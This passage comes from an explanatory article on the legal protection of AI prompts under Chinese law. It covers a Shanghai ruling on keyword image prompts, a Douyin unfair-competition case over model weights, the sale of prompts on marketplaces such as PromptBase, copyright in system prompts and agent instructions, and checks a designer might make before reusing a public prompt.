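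An earlier case is more encouraging for prompt owners. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* lists a decision on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The video platform Douyin sued the operator of a rival app over a copied model that turned people's photographs into comics, and the courts treated the copying as unfair. The case shows that the law can protect an AI asset even if it is not a copyright work.

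The Shanghai company would have found it hard to extend that reasoning to its prompts. Training a model takes data, engineers and computing power, whereas the company had written six short lists and displayed them where others could read them. It would also have had to show that the defendants harmed its business by dishonest means. A court that accepted a claim based only on the reuse of unprotected public words would give the company much of the control it had failed to get through copyright. The claim would have been stronger if the defendants had copied a large private library of prompts, or had led buyers to believe that their art book came from the company.

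The remaining option is to edit the picture and claim copyright in the result. Technology's Legal Edge describes a picture of half a heart for which such a claim succeeded, partly because its maker had reworked it in Photoshop. This approach suits people who sell pictures, because they can publish the image and keep the prompt private. It doesn't stop someone who finds the prompt from using it to make a noticeably different picture.

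### Selling prompts

Online marketplaces sell ready-made prompts. The best known, PromptBase, also offers custom prompts. Wu reports that it has more than 300,000 users, but this figure comes from the company and gives little idea of what sellers earn.

Prompts are awkward to sell because buyers want to see sample pictures first, and the samples help people guess the text. Once a buyer has the text, they can copy it for free. Wu warns that prices can collapse after people copy a prompt or work it out from its results, and that a prompt enters the public domain once its author sells it. The second claim is too broad, because selling a prompt to one customer under a confidentiality agreement does not make it public. But a seller will struggle to claim that a prompt is secret if thousands of anonymous customers have bought it.

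The Shanghai ruling mainly affects what a seller of keyword prompts can do after a buyer posts one publicly. The seller may have a contract claim against that buyer but probably has no copyright claim in China against anyone who reads the post. The ruling did not make it unlawful to sell keyword prompts or remove the need to pay for them. However, sellers should avoid advertising an exclusive copyright licence to a list of style words, because the buyer may be getting no exclusive right.

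Sellers would do better to charge for things that are harder to copy, such as custom work or regular updates. Updates are valuable because, as Wu notes, a prompt's worth depends on the model. A prompt tuned for Midjourney in 2022 may be unnecessary now that newer models handle ordinary sentences well.

### System prompts and agent instructions

Long system prompts and instructions for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) have a better chance of copyright protection under the Huangpu court's criteria than short image prompts. They often contain full sentences in a logical order, and their writers have more room for choice.

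A prompt's function can still determine most of its wording. The article on American law gives the example of "Blog Promotion Package", a reusable prompt. It has ChatGPT turn one blog post into two LinkedIn articles and nine short posts, in a professional and warm tone, for readers such as company lawyers and executives. Its parts fit together better than those of prompt five, but nearly every line specifies a result. Another marketing manager who wanted the same package could easily write much the same instructions.

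A system prompt for a fictional character could be original in the same way as a character sketch for a novel if the writer has invented the character's childhood, grudges and way of speaking. Instructions for an agent that approves refunds would usually get much narrower protection, perhaps only against nearly exact copying, and a competitor could reuse the procedure in its own words.

A creative text can be a trade secret and a copyright work at the same time. In one of the regulator's six cases, a production assistant in Chongqing downloaded an unpublished script for a short drama from the employer's restricted system and gave it to another company, which filmed it without knowing where it came from. The regulator treated the script as a trade secret and fined the assistant 50,000 yuan. It noted in its commentary that copyright, unlike secrecy, continues after publication. The Shanghai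 company had compared its prompts to a screenplay, but the author of a screenplay could have used either kind of protection.

### Before reusing a public prompt

Suppose a stationery designer finds prompt two, the turquoise butterfly, and wants to use it for wrapping paper.

The designer should first check whether the prompt contains creative writing. Prompt two has none, so copying it is unlikely to infringe copyright in China, though the result is less certain abroad. Rewriting it takes a minute and removes most of the remaining risk. If the prompt were the story of Brother Anselm, the designer should get permission or write a different story.

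The designer should next check where the prompt came from. A prompt bought on a marketplace may come with limits on commercial use or sharing, and a public gallery has its own terms. If the prompt came from a former employee of another studio, the designer should find out whether that person was free to pass it on.

The picture needs a separate check. Mucha died in 1939, so copyright in his art has expired in China and the European Union, but a prompt that names a living artist or a cartoon character could produce something close to a protected work. The designer should run an image search and compare the result with the picture that appeared beside the prompt. Someone who found the prompt next to the company's butterfly would find it hard to deny having seen the butterfly, and having seen it would count against them under the Supreme People's Court's September opinion.

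The last check is whether the designer and the company sell to the same customers. Jung says disputes often start when someone uses a practically identical picture commercially in the same market. Using the prompt for a private birthday card carries very little risk. If the company already sells butterfly wrapping paper, the designer should change the design substantially or ask for permission.
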